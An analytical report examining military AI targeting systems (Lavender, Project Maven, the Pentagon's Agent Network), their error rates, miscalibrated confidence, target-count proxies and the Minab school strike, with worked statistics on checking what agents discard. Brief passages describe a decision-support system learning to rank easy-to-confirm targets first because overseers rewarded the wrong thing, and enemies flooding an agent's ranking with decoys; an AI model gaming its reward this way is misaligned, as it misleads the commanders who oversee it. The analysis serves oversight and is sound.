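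A sample taken at the high threshold would have shown the list to be about 89% correct, close to what the army reportedly found. If staff then lowered the threshold but kept quoting that result, they would believe that one target in ten was wrong when the true share was nearly one in two. They would have to check a new sample at each threshold, and it is unclear whether anyone did so for Lavender. Nor can anyone multiply 37,000 by 10% and conclude that Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people, because the error rate and the total may come from different thresholds.

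Some of the officers defended the statistical approach. One argued that verifying a junior militant is not worth an intelligence officer's time, and that in war one accepts the margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His point has some force, since grieving analysts also make mistakes and a classifier at least applies the same test to everyone. But both arguments depend on knowing how large the margin of error is. When officers move the threshold to meet the day's demand for targets, the margin changes too, so an officer who accepted a 10% error rate may be working with a much higher one.

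### Who counted as an operative

The second possible misspecification is in the training data. A source who had worked with the data science team told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included data from employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, some of them civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. He thought this made Lavender more likely to select civilians when the army applied it to the whole population.

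This is one person's testimony, although he was well placed to know. Other sources said that Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives, as one would expect if he is right. These mistakes are only weak evidence about the labels, because a classifier trained on perfect labels could make them too. A rescue worker may speak to the same people as a fighter, just as Zaidan's calls probably resembled a courier's.

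B.'s testimony is harder to interpret. He said that the total depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is", and that under a broader definition the machine began to bring up civil defence staff and police. "The bar" could mean the rating threshold or the definition of an operative. Lowering the threshold adds people from further down the ranking without changing anyone's rating. If the definition in the training data changes, the developers have to retrain the classifier, and a civil defence worker who used to rank near the bottom may then rank near the top. Andersin reads the reports as evidence of a shifting definition. An investigator would need the training labels and a log of the threshold settings to settle the question.

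The IDF's rules allow analysts to designate a person as a target if he belongs to an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or takes a direct part in hostilities. Working in civil defence meets neither condition. If the source is right about the labels, Lavender's definition of a target was broader than the one the IDF says it uses.

A loose definition can also distort the accuracy check. Suppose that 20,000 of the non-members in the same invented territory work for the police or civil defence, and that the developers label such people as operatives. The classifier flags 15,000 members, 5,000 of these employees and 1,900 other people. Checkers who use the developers' definition count 20,000 of the 21,900 as correct and report an accuracy of 91%. Checkers who count only members of the armed group as correct report 68% for the same list.

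The checkers reportedly tested whether people in the sample were affiliated with Hamas. B. took the result to mean that 10% of the targets did not belong to the military wing. But affiliation with Hamas is broader than membership of its military wing, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government. If the checkers counted any affiliation, well over 10% of the targets could have been outside the military wing.

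### Why checking for a man is not enough

According to the officers, the army assumed that the military wings had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. Checking that a target was male could therefore catch a case in which a militant had given his phone to his wife. But B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when the target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", all of whom would pass the check because they were male.

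A check helps only if its results tend to differ between correct and incorrect targets. At the low threshold in the invented example, 19,400 non-members are on the list. Even if half of them were women, a perfect check for sex would leave 9,700 men, and 29% of the shortened list would still be wrong. The share of women among the errors would probably be smaller, because the classifier selects people who resemble known militants, nearly all of whom are men. If one in ten of the non-members were a woman, 42% of the remaining names would be wrong.

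Listening to a target's voice to confirm that he is male, however carefully, would not reveal that a civil defence worker had been wrongly defined as an operative. The officer would have to ask what the person does and whether that makes him a lawful target. More time alone would not be enough. If the officer had been told that employees of Hamas-run ministries were operatives, spending twenty minutes confirming that the man drew a salary from one would make the officer more confident in approving him.

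The examination the IDF describes could catch this kind of error, because it requires the analyst to return to the underlying sources and apply the legal definition of a target. So the dispute over whether analysts did this matters more than whether Lavender is a "system" or a "database". Andersin argues that a 20-second check of sex cannot satisfy the legal duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, even if it happens only occasionally. She also warns that a misleadingly high confidence score may lead a commander to rely too much on a recommendation. A later section describes experiments on this tendency.

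### Success counted in targets

In earlier wars, the supply of targets limited the bombing. Sources told +972 Magazine that the air force, striking 100 to 200 targets a day, ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2019, the army set up a Targets Administrative Division with hundreds of officers and soldiers to speed up target production with AI. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, later said that the army had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that in 2021 the machine produced 100 a day. His comparison does not show how many of the 100 were good targets.

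A source who had worked in the division said "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate", and that there was no time to look into a target in depth. The pace rose further after October 2023. The IDF announced that it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or roughly 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021. These figures cover every kind of target, and the IDF did not report how many came from the Gospel. Its spokesperson said at the time that the system used automatic tools to "produce targets at a fast pace". This is hard to reconcile with the IDF's claim in its later article that the tools cannot generate targets on their own, although the spokesperson may have meant that analysts produced them with the system's help.

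The demand for more targets also affected the tracking software, Where's Daddy?, which alerted officers when a marked person entered his family's home. One source told the magazine that he had added about 1,200 people to it on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He said that in retrospect this seemed a serious decision, and that senior officers did not make such decisions.

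Commanders also counted deaths. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a 2025 investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reports that Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200, sent his subordinates a daily graph of militants killed. Three sources said he presented this "war dashboard" as a measure of the army's success. Itzhak Brik, a retired major general, said that because the army measured success by the number killed, people lied about how many they had killed.

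The investigation offers a way to test his claim. The army's Southern Command had estimated, without a list of names, that about 17,000 militants were dead by late 2024. A classified intelligence database recorded about 8,900 named militants as dead by May 2025. Sources said the database probably missed some militants, but its count was only about half the earlier estimate. The IDF confirmed that the database exists. In its first reply to the journalists, it did not dispute the figures, but three weeks later it called them incorrect without explaining why.

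Using the number of targets as a proxy for military progress is the best supported of the three possible misspecifications. The evidence comes from separate investigations and includes statements by a named former chief of staff and a named retired general. It concerns the people using the systems, however, and nobody has reported that developers trained Lavender or the Gospel to produce as many targets as possible. Staff judged by the count could engage in specification gaming by lowering a threshold or adding names to a tracking list, and the software let them raise the count quickly.

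### Was it the wrong goal?

Calling any of this misspecification assumes that the army wanted the careful selection of lawful targets that the IDF describes. Some critics don't accept that assumption. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. In his view, a system that produced targets at great speed did what the leadership wanted.

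Some statements by officials and officers support this. Two days after the Hamas attack, the IDF's spokesperson said that the emphasis was on damage and not on accuracy. Two of the officers who spoke about Lavender described an atmosphere of revenge. The IDF's written rules are evidence against it, and the army reportedly tested Lavender before relying on it, which suggests that at least some people cared whether the targets were militants. The leadership may also have wanted both, or different commanders may have wanted different things. The public evidence does not show which goal governed the work from day to day.

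Lavender's error rate also can't be inferred from the number of civilians who died. The 2025 investigation compared the 8,900 militants in the intelligence database with the 53,000 deaths that Gaza's health ministry had counted by then, and concluded that at least 83% of the dead were civilians. Those deaths had many causes besides mistaken identity. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. Another officer, called A., gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians inside. If the army bombed only houses like that one and Lavender never misidentified anyone, ten of every eleven people killed would still be civilians.

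## Maven, from labelling objects in images to reports no human has edited

As far as outsiders know, SKYNET and Lavender each used a trained classifier for one task. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense began in 2017, started the same way, with classifiers that marked objects in drone video. By 2026 it had become a platform that combines more than a hundred data sources, ranks ways to strike a target and uses language models to answer questions about the enemy. American officials have often discussed it publicly, but most of them were promoting it, and they have said much more about its speed than its accuracy.

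The name Maven now covers two things. NGA Maven, which detects objects in images, belongs to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency for intelligence from imagery and maps. The Maven Smart System, built mainly by the software company Palantir, is the platform on which people view those detections alongside other data.

### Labels on drone video

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded so much video that analysts never reviewed some of it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* In April 2017 the deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work, approved Maven, a project under Marine colonel Drew Cukor to review the footage with software. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, describes the demonstration that won Work over. For $120,000, a start-up had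 trained a model to put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared.

At this stage, people decided in advance which objects to detect, labelled the examples and picked the video feeds. The software determined only whether a patch of the image matched a label, and an analyst judged whether the vehicle it had marked was of interest.

The military began using the first models in combat in December 2017, and accounts of how well they worked differ widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a figure of about 80% accuracy in identifying people, vehicles and types of building a week after combat trials began in the Middle East. Kraus describes special operators in Somalia who found the software useless and disconnected it. They later put it to some use, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

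The two accounts may concern different deployments. They could also both be true of the same model, because most of what a drone films is empty ground, which creates the same base-rate problem that SKYNET had. Distribution shift was also a factor. Jack Shanahan, the general who oversaw the project, said that a real location always differed from the training videos, for example by having scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals. Although the detector was noisy, Kraus reports that during one live raid an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

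### From labels to a ranked list of weapons

Google, an early partner, decided not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. By then Cukor had begun looking for a platform that could display Maven's detections together with other data, and Palantir's prototype largely won out. In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment force, began testing it for targeting in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers practising the whole sequence, from finding possible targets and filtering out unlawful ones to firing live rounds at practice targets.

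The platform puts every feed on one map. Manson counted 179 data sources at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, in 2024. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around each possible target. When a user selects a box, the software proposes aircraft or other weapons, ranked by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Cukor told an interviewer in March 2026 that before such tools, his people spent 97% of their time assembling the data and 3% analysing it.

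People still set the labels, the feeds and the ranking criteria in advance, but the software now determined what an analyst looked at first and which weapon headed the list. Its effect on what analysts look at matters more for analysis than its ranking of weapons, because when thousands of other objects have yellow boxes around them, an analyst may never look closely at a truck without one.

The system became known for its use in the war in Ukraine. From 2022 the corps used it to pass "points of interest" to Ukrainian forces, sharing 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest, according to Kraus.

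### Language models on the platform

In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic to bring its language model, Claude, to classified networks. CSIS, which reviewed unpublished Palantir documents, lists several tools that the Maven Smart System gained from such models. One analyses documents that users upload. Another, Maven Agent Studio, provides assistants with access to an organisation's own data and tools. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections, identify patterns across time and help analysts interpret what an adversary intends.

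In the river example, a Maven detector could mark pontoon trucks, and people would have decided beforehand what counts as one. A user could then ask a language model whether the week's detections suggest a crossing. The model's training and the text it receives would determine what counts as a sign of a crossing, just as they determine what counts as important under a standing goal such as "report important developments". The model would therefore make some of the judgments that the fusion cell made when it wrote indicators.

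Maven counts as an AI agent only if a unit lets the assistant choose its own next steps. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, drone detections went into what the company calls an AIP Agent, which recommended next steps. CSIS's account doesn't establish how many steps such a tool can take before a person has to approve one.

The model may also change. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for "any lawful use", the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Palantir says its software can run other companies' models, which would keep the platform working. But a different model might pick out a different pattern from the same week of detections, and a user who typed the same question would have no obvious sign that the criterion had changed.

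None of this has slowed the platform's spread. A March 2026 memo made it a program of record, which means it is formally approved and has its own place in the budget. By September, the Pentagon's AI chief was claiming that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

### A thousand decisions an hour

Two claims about Maven's output appear in nearly every account of it, and both go back to Probasco's report of August 2024. She wrote that army leaders had a "vision" they hoped to reach, of units making 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* called this the ultimate goal. It was still a goal in May 2025, when NGA's director, Frank Whitworth, repeated it at an industry conference. The agency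 published his remarks as *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*.

By 2026 the goal was being reported as a capability. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Whitworth, as NGA's director, said in March that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. But Whitworth had left that post in November 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*, so at least part of the attribution is wrong. Recommendations are also easier to produce than decisions, because they can be generated without anyone considering them. None of these accounts describes a unit that reached 1,000 recommendations or decisions an hour.

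If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. If two people had to check every target, they would have 36 seconds each. That might be plenty of time to dismiss an obvious haystack. But dismissals count towards the total, so a detector that marks more haystacks makes the goal easier to reach. The army's phrase includes "high-quality", but the public accounts contain no test of quality.

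The other claim is that about 20 people matched the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Whitworth said in 2025 that they could "even exceed" it. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Probasco's report, repeated the comparison in 2026, citing her report, so the many repetitions add little evidence. Probasco studied how the corps developed the software and deliberately left out details of how it works. Her report does not specify which measure of performance the 20 people matched. They also worked in exercises rather than in a war against an enemy who was trying to hide, as the 2003 cell did.

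A count of 20 also leaves out people who work on the system outside the targeting cell. Probasco found that at least 21 software and AI companies had helped develop it. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* page links to a report that the agency planned to spend more than $700 million on labelling images to train its models. The cell may well save a lot of labour, but some of the work has moved elsewhere.

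According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 a day with them. The higher figure is about 208 an hour, a fifth of the army's goal. CSIS credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026. All these figures measure volume, and none gives the share of targets that analysts had identified correctly.

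Whitworth's speech shows how easily speed becomes a proxy for accuracy. He told the conference that nothing in targeting is more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants. He then said the best way to measure a year's progress was "how quickly you're running inference", meaning how fast the models turn images into detections. A fast model can still mislabel a school bus. Whitworth added that people must train the machines to be right and that NGA had begun to accredit its models, with two approved so far, but the improvement he quantified was an 80% reduction in delay.

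Speed also affects the people who check the targets. Manson interviewed an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as targets appeared, though he could see little of why the software had flagged them. He may have been right to accept them all, but one officer's recollection and the number of times he clicked aren't enough to tell.

### Accuracy when conditions change

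Published accuracy figures are few and old. The first set came from Joe O'Callaghan, the colonel who led the 18th Airborne Corps's work with Maven, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported it in 2021. In the test behind those figures, algorithms narrowed the data and analysts checked what remained, which cut the work from more than 320 minutes to about an hour. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* relays a second set, which Bloomberg published in 2024. The table also includes an Air Force experiment that, as far as public accounts show, did not involve Maven.

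| Year of report | Test | Software alone | Analysts alone | Analysts guided by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18th Airborne Corps | 44% | about 85% | over 95% |
| 2024 | 18th Airborne Corps | about 60% | 84% | no figure |
| 2021 | Air Force experimental model, after a change of sensor | about 25% | no figure | no figure |

The rise from 44% to about 60% may reflect better software, but the tests may also have measured different things. O'Callaghan's figures measure precision, according to the magazine, whereas the later ones measure how often Maven and the analysts identified objects correctly.

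The figure of over 95% is the best argument for the system, because it suggests that an analyst with a weak detector does better than an analyst alone. How much better depends on what the analysts left unexamined. In a hypothetical example, a set of images contains 100 rocket launchers. The software marks 60 of them, along with 76 other objects, so its precision is 44%. An analyst checks only the marked objects and removes all but three of the mistakes. Precision rises to 95%, but the other 40 launchers are still missed. If the analyst also searched what the software left unmarked, they would find more launchers but save less time.

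Maven's accuracy also depends on terrain and weather. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* notes that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate fell elsewhere. Soldiers told Probasco that they had seen an algorithm get worse as the weather shifted. They reported it to the developers, who were working in 90-day cycles and quickly improved the model. Units ought to handle distribution shift this way, but it's much easier in an exercise, where somebody knows where the practice targets are. In a war, a unit may not notice that accuracy has dropped until it has struck the wrong target.

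The Air Force experiment is a clear published case of software whose accuracy fell sharply while its confidence stayed high. Major General Daniel Simpson described it in December 2021, and *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported his remarks. Developers had trained the model on data from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson, who blamed the training data, said the model was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence implied that it was right 90% of the time.

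The model produces a confidence score with each detection. The score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that detections with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Suppose an analyst hides everything below 80% and sees 100 detections at 90%. The analyst expects ten mistakes, but under Simpson's changed conditions there would be about 75, and raising the threshold to 85% would remove none of them. Calibration matters for Maven because the person who can authorise an attack receives the system's confidence levels, according to Whitworth in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*.

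Simpson gave rounded figures in a talk and didn't say how many images were used. The testers also changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so the result can't show which change reduced accuracy. It does show that confidence can stay high when accuracy falls sharply.

These figures are too old to describe Maven in 2026. NGA's page lists accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance as one of the objectives Maven has helped commanders with, but gives no numbers. Whitworth's successor, Michele Bredenkamp, also gave none in her written testimony to Congress, *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture* (2026), where she described computer vision as a way for analysts to triage images quickly. The models have probably improved since 2024, but outsiders can't check by how much, or in what weather.

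### The "machine-generated" label

NGA also sends out some intelligence products that no analyst has edited. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that, according to Whitworth, a template around each one labels it "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). He said the template made clear to readers, who include combat commanders and the president, that what they were looking at "has not been touched by human hands".

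NGA was already using the label for fully machine-generated intelligence by 3 June 2025, when Whitworth said in a talk that the agency had adopted the template. The first product to carry the label went out earlier, on a date NGA has not announced. Tom's Hardware wrote in March 2026 that Maven would begin sending such intelligence to commanders by June 2026, but the words it quotes from Whitworth come from a Breaking Defense article about the 2025 talk, published on 5 June 2025 (Freedberg, 2025). June 2026 can't be the start, though it could refer to a planned expansion.

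Whitworth said that the label contains a matrix showing whether a machine handled the dissemination, the exploitation of the image (working out what it shows), or both. The matrix therefore distinguishes a product that an analyst wrote and software only sent from one in which software also identified a shape as a missile launcher. Software also fills in the label, using information in the product.

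Suppose the commander at the river receives a product that reports three pontoon trucks in the wood behind the ferry landing at dawn, with both boxes marked as machine work. The commander learns that no analyst has looked at the image, and so has a good reason to ask one to. Judging by the details NGA has made public, the label would not show how confident the model was, whether its developers had trained it on trucks under trees, how often it is wrong in such conditions, or which images the software had set aside as empty. NGA has not released the template or its full text, so the real label may contain some of this.

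"Not touched by human hands" is also true only of the last stage. People chose the objects the model looks for, labelled its training images and decided who receives the product. If they had left out a type of object, such as tracked ferries, the matrix would not show the omission.

Whitworth wanted readers to "possibly ask additional questions". They can ask an analyst why he or she identified a shape as a truck and not a shed, but if a machine generated the report, somebody first has to open the image and do the analysis that automation had replaced. Whitworth accepted that in targeting, warning and safety of navigation, a model may need to be "humble enough" to let a human double-check.

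### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iran, but weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have.

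The Pentagon opened an investigation in March. Its results were still unpublished in July, when The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. Most of what outsiders know about the investigation's findings comes from a September 2026 Bloomberg report. Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, including some who took part in the investigation, and other outlets relayed what they said.

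On their account, the error began in the main US targeting database, which still listed the school's site as a facility of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the compound by about 2017. Images from 2018 show painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 a US analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, staff reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the entry.

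Other safeguards failed too. The order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the Pentagon had cut the teams that map where civilians are, and that no one from those teams reviewed the Minab site. It also reports that staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the work on target lists that had once taken hours.

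AI's reported role in the strike is narrower than many headlines imply. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to catch outdated or contradictory intelligence, which it did not do. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. By the officials' account, these staff overestimated what the software did and may have dropped some of their own checks as a result.

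There is no public evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* calls the strike a human error caused by faulty historical data. It adds that AI tools were "almost certainly involved" somewhere in tracking or planning for this target, an inference from how widely US forces use them. The claim that a language model picked the school has even less support. News reports say the military used Claude through Maven during the war, but the published accounts of the inquiry do not connect Claude to Minab.

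It is plausible that AI was still a cause in a weaker sense. If Maven made it possible to prepare more than 1,000 targets for one day, it also made it possible to strike that many with too few people checking. But commanders chose the pace, and a slower staff that trusted the same database might have made the same mistake. Deadly errors also happen without Maven, as in 2021, when a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who believed that AI on the drone's video feed would have saved them, but nobody can test that claim either.

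The failure at Minab is hard to class as goal misspecification inside the software. If the officials are right, Maven passed on a false database entry, and its users' assumptions about it did not match what it had been built to do. Data fusion could not correct the entry because the 2019 note was in a system that the targeting process did not draw on.

After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the functions had already found some anomalies. Such a tool might have compared the old military label with the images of a football pitch. It would have found the analyst's note only if someone had connected the two databases.

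## The Pentagon's Agent Network, which scans intelligence continuously

A language-model assistant on Maven starts work when a user asks it something. On 25 June 2026 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, announced a project called Agent Network. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that instead "continuously scan defense intelligence and operational systems" and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds".

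The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is responsible for speeding up the department's use of AI, leads Agent Network with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Palantir provides the command software that underpins Maven. Lumbra, a newer company led by former soldiers and intelligence officers, provides software that coordinates agents. The department said that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision.

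Officials have published little since. In mid-September, CDAO's project list still described Agent Network in a single sentence with no technical detail. Perez, a reporter for the trade site MeriTalk, wrote that the first uses would be military decision-making and "predictive targeting", and that the department wanted one common network of agents so that units would not each have to build their own. In May, Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) had described the aim as embedding agents in command systems such as Maven. CDAO's history page, *Organization*, describes a phased approach that starts with a framework for agents and deploys "initial targeting agents within the first year". The launch was therefore probably the start of a programme rather than the delivery of a finished tool, although the June release used the present tense.

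### A strategy that measures speed

Agent Network is the second of seven "pace-setting projects" that Hegseth listed in the AI strategy the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. It was to develop agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Hegseth gave each project six months to produce a first demonstration with its users, and the department announced Agent Network two weeks before that deadline.

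Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what people want from it, so a misspecified goal is one form of imperfect alignment. The strategy doesn't estimate either risk. His claim could still be true, since a carefully tested system can't warn a commander of an attack if it is still in the laboratory.

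The strategy's measures of success also favour speed. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to report every month on how fast each project deploys its tools and how much they shorten operations. He also told it to measure usage and "mission impact", and said that future funding would depend mainly on those results. Mission impact could include accuracy, but the memo doesn't define it. The other measures are poor proxies for good intelligence, because an agent can overlook an important report without slowing down or giving its users a reason to use it less.

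Two further orders affect testing. Hegseth wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". A new board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. In June the department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network. It can keep that promise and meet the 30-day target if the tests are fast, but results for one model may not apply to the model that replaces it a month later.

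### What is not public

Four things would let an outsider judge the system, and the department has published none of them:

- Which models the agents run on. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, according to Lee (2026), in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, but it has not connected any of their models to Agent Network.
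- The objective, meaning both the standing instruction that the agents receive and any score that developers use to train or select them.
- The rule that determines what a commander gets to see. It could be a numerical threshold, a fixed number of items per day or a fresh judgment by the model each time.
- The error rates, both for the items that the agents show and for those they leave out.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knew the display rule could try to avoid triggering it. The commands may also know much more than the public does. But a commander needs the last two items to interpret a screen that shows little or nothing, whether or not anyone else learns them.

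### Importance without a question

The department said Agent Network would shorten the time it takes to "identify a critical development". This is a standing goal, much like "report important developments". At the river, an agent with only that goal would have to rank six trucks on a forest road against an explosion at a fuel depot 200 kilometres away, and might well rank the explosion first.

The ranking could draw on the standing instruction, the model's training or what commanders opened in the past. Developers could also give the agents each command's current intelligence requirements. That would remove much of the difficulty by giving the agents questions to work from, but staffs often fail to update the list of requirements, so the questions could be out of date. The department has not said whether Agent Network does this.

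Training can distort the ranking even if everyone involved wants the right thing. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system whose overseers inadvertently reward the wrong thing, so it learns to put low-value targets that are easy to confirm ahead of high-value ones. A tank on an open road is easier to confirm than route markers on a trail, though the markers may be the better sign of a crossing. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that researchers have observed such failures in experiments with advanced models, but they argue only that military systems could plausibly have them too.

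Many reports also matter only in combination. Six trucks, a few traffic controllers and a battery of guns that has moved forward are each unremarkable, so an agent that scores reports one at a time could discard all three. An agent that looks for combinations has too many to examine, since 10,000 reports form about 50 million pairs alone. It needs a hypothesis to narrow the search, such as "the brigade is preparing to cross". The staff's indicators used to supply that hypothesis. Without them, the agent has to come up with its own, and the operator may never learn which hypotheses it didn't try.

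An enemy can also exploit the ranking. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of misleading inputs such as spoofed sensor data. If a screen has room for 40 items a day, an enemy who produces 40 convincing decoys can push everything else off it without hiding any real activity.

Operators can see only one of the two kinds of error. If the agent shows a convoy of hay lorries as a military column, the commander can open the image, see the hay and dismiss it. If the agent discards the pontoon trucks, nothing appears on the screen. Training on operators' reactions would therefore make false alarms rarer while the misses continued, and the system would seem to improve.

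### What a sample of discarded items can show

The staff can look for relevant items the agent missed by reading some of what it discarded. Suppose 10,000 items arrive in a day and the agent shows 40 of them. An analyst picks 300 of the remaining 9,960 at random, reads them and finds nothing relevant.

If a share *p* of the discarded items is relevant, the chance that a random 300 will include none is about (1 − *p*)^300. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with an empty sample, the analyst sets that chance at 5%:

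(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The analyst can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the discarded items are relevant. Dividing three by the sample size is a shortcut to the same figure. But 1% of 9,960 is about 100, so the agent could still be discarding up to about 100 relevant items every day.

Reporting this result as "a miss rate below 1%" could mislead the commander, because the 1% is a share of the discarded items, and the commander cares about the share of relevant items that the agent found. If all 40 items on the screen were relevant and the agent discarded another 100 relevant items, its recall was 40 out of 140, or 29%. An agent with perfect recall would also have produced an empty sample.

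Larger samples narrow the range but take analysts longer to review. The table assumes that an analyst needs one minute per item, that no sample contains a relevant item, and that all 40 displayed items were relevant.

| Discarded items read | Reading time | Relevant items that may still be lost that day | Lowest recall compatible with the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 hours | about 100 | 29% |
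| 1,000 | 17 hours | about 28 | 59% |
| 2,600 | 43 hours | about 10 | 80% |

The staff could check 300 items a day for ten days, for a sample of 3,000. If all of them are irrelevant, the upper bound falls to an average of about ten lost items a day. But pooling the samples this way assumes that nothing changed over the ten days. If developers replaced the model on day six, or the enemy began to move only at night, the earlier samples would be weak evidence about the later days. With a new model every month or so, the staff would have to keep restarting the sample.

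Even very good average performance may not help with a rare and important report. If the agent discards only one relevant item, the sighting of the pontoon trucks, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it.

A more direct test is for the staff to plant two realistic reports of bridging equipment in the stream every day for 30 days. If the agent shows all 60, the staff can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 20 reports of that kind. The test takes a little extra reading time, but it measures recall only for things that someone thought to plant, and a staff could have put those same things in a specific instruction.

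Both checks require the analyst to know what "relevant" means. An analyst who has never heard of the river crossing will mark a discarded report of route markers as irrelevant, and the sample will appear to contain no wrongly discarded reports. So the analyst needs to know the question that the standing goal left out.

### The case for scanning everything

The strongest argument for Agent Network is that analysts already miss most of what armed forces collect. Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Lee that there is "more data being collected than there are trained eyeballs". He said that in about 2019 a model could count 20 people in a photograph, whereas current models can also detect that none of them were there the day before and that they are standing beside a particular vehicle. He thinks the software can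 almost write the first draft of an intelligence report.

The agent in the sampling example looks much better when compared with a human staff. Suppose 140 of the day's 10,000 items are relevant and the analysts have time to read 500. Reading at random, they would find about seven. An agent that finds 40 and misses 100 still finds almost six times as many, and a commander would be foolish to reject it for having a recall of only 29%.

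Analysts start with the reports most likely to answer the commander's questions rather than reading at random, so they would probably find more than seven, and perhaps more than 40 if the questions were good. If the questions are poor or out of date, the agent has a better chance of finding more than the analysts do. A command could run this comparison, and the result would be more useful than the number of seconds an option takes to appear.

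Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, make a related argument for "agentic alerting". They work for Scale AI, a company that sells such systems, and they describe operators as "blinded by noise". In their design, when a cheap sensor picks up an anomaly, an agent immediately directs a better sensor to check it. This could reduce both kinds of error because the agent could follow up weak signals that a busy staff would ignore, although it would still miss anything the first sensor didn't flag.

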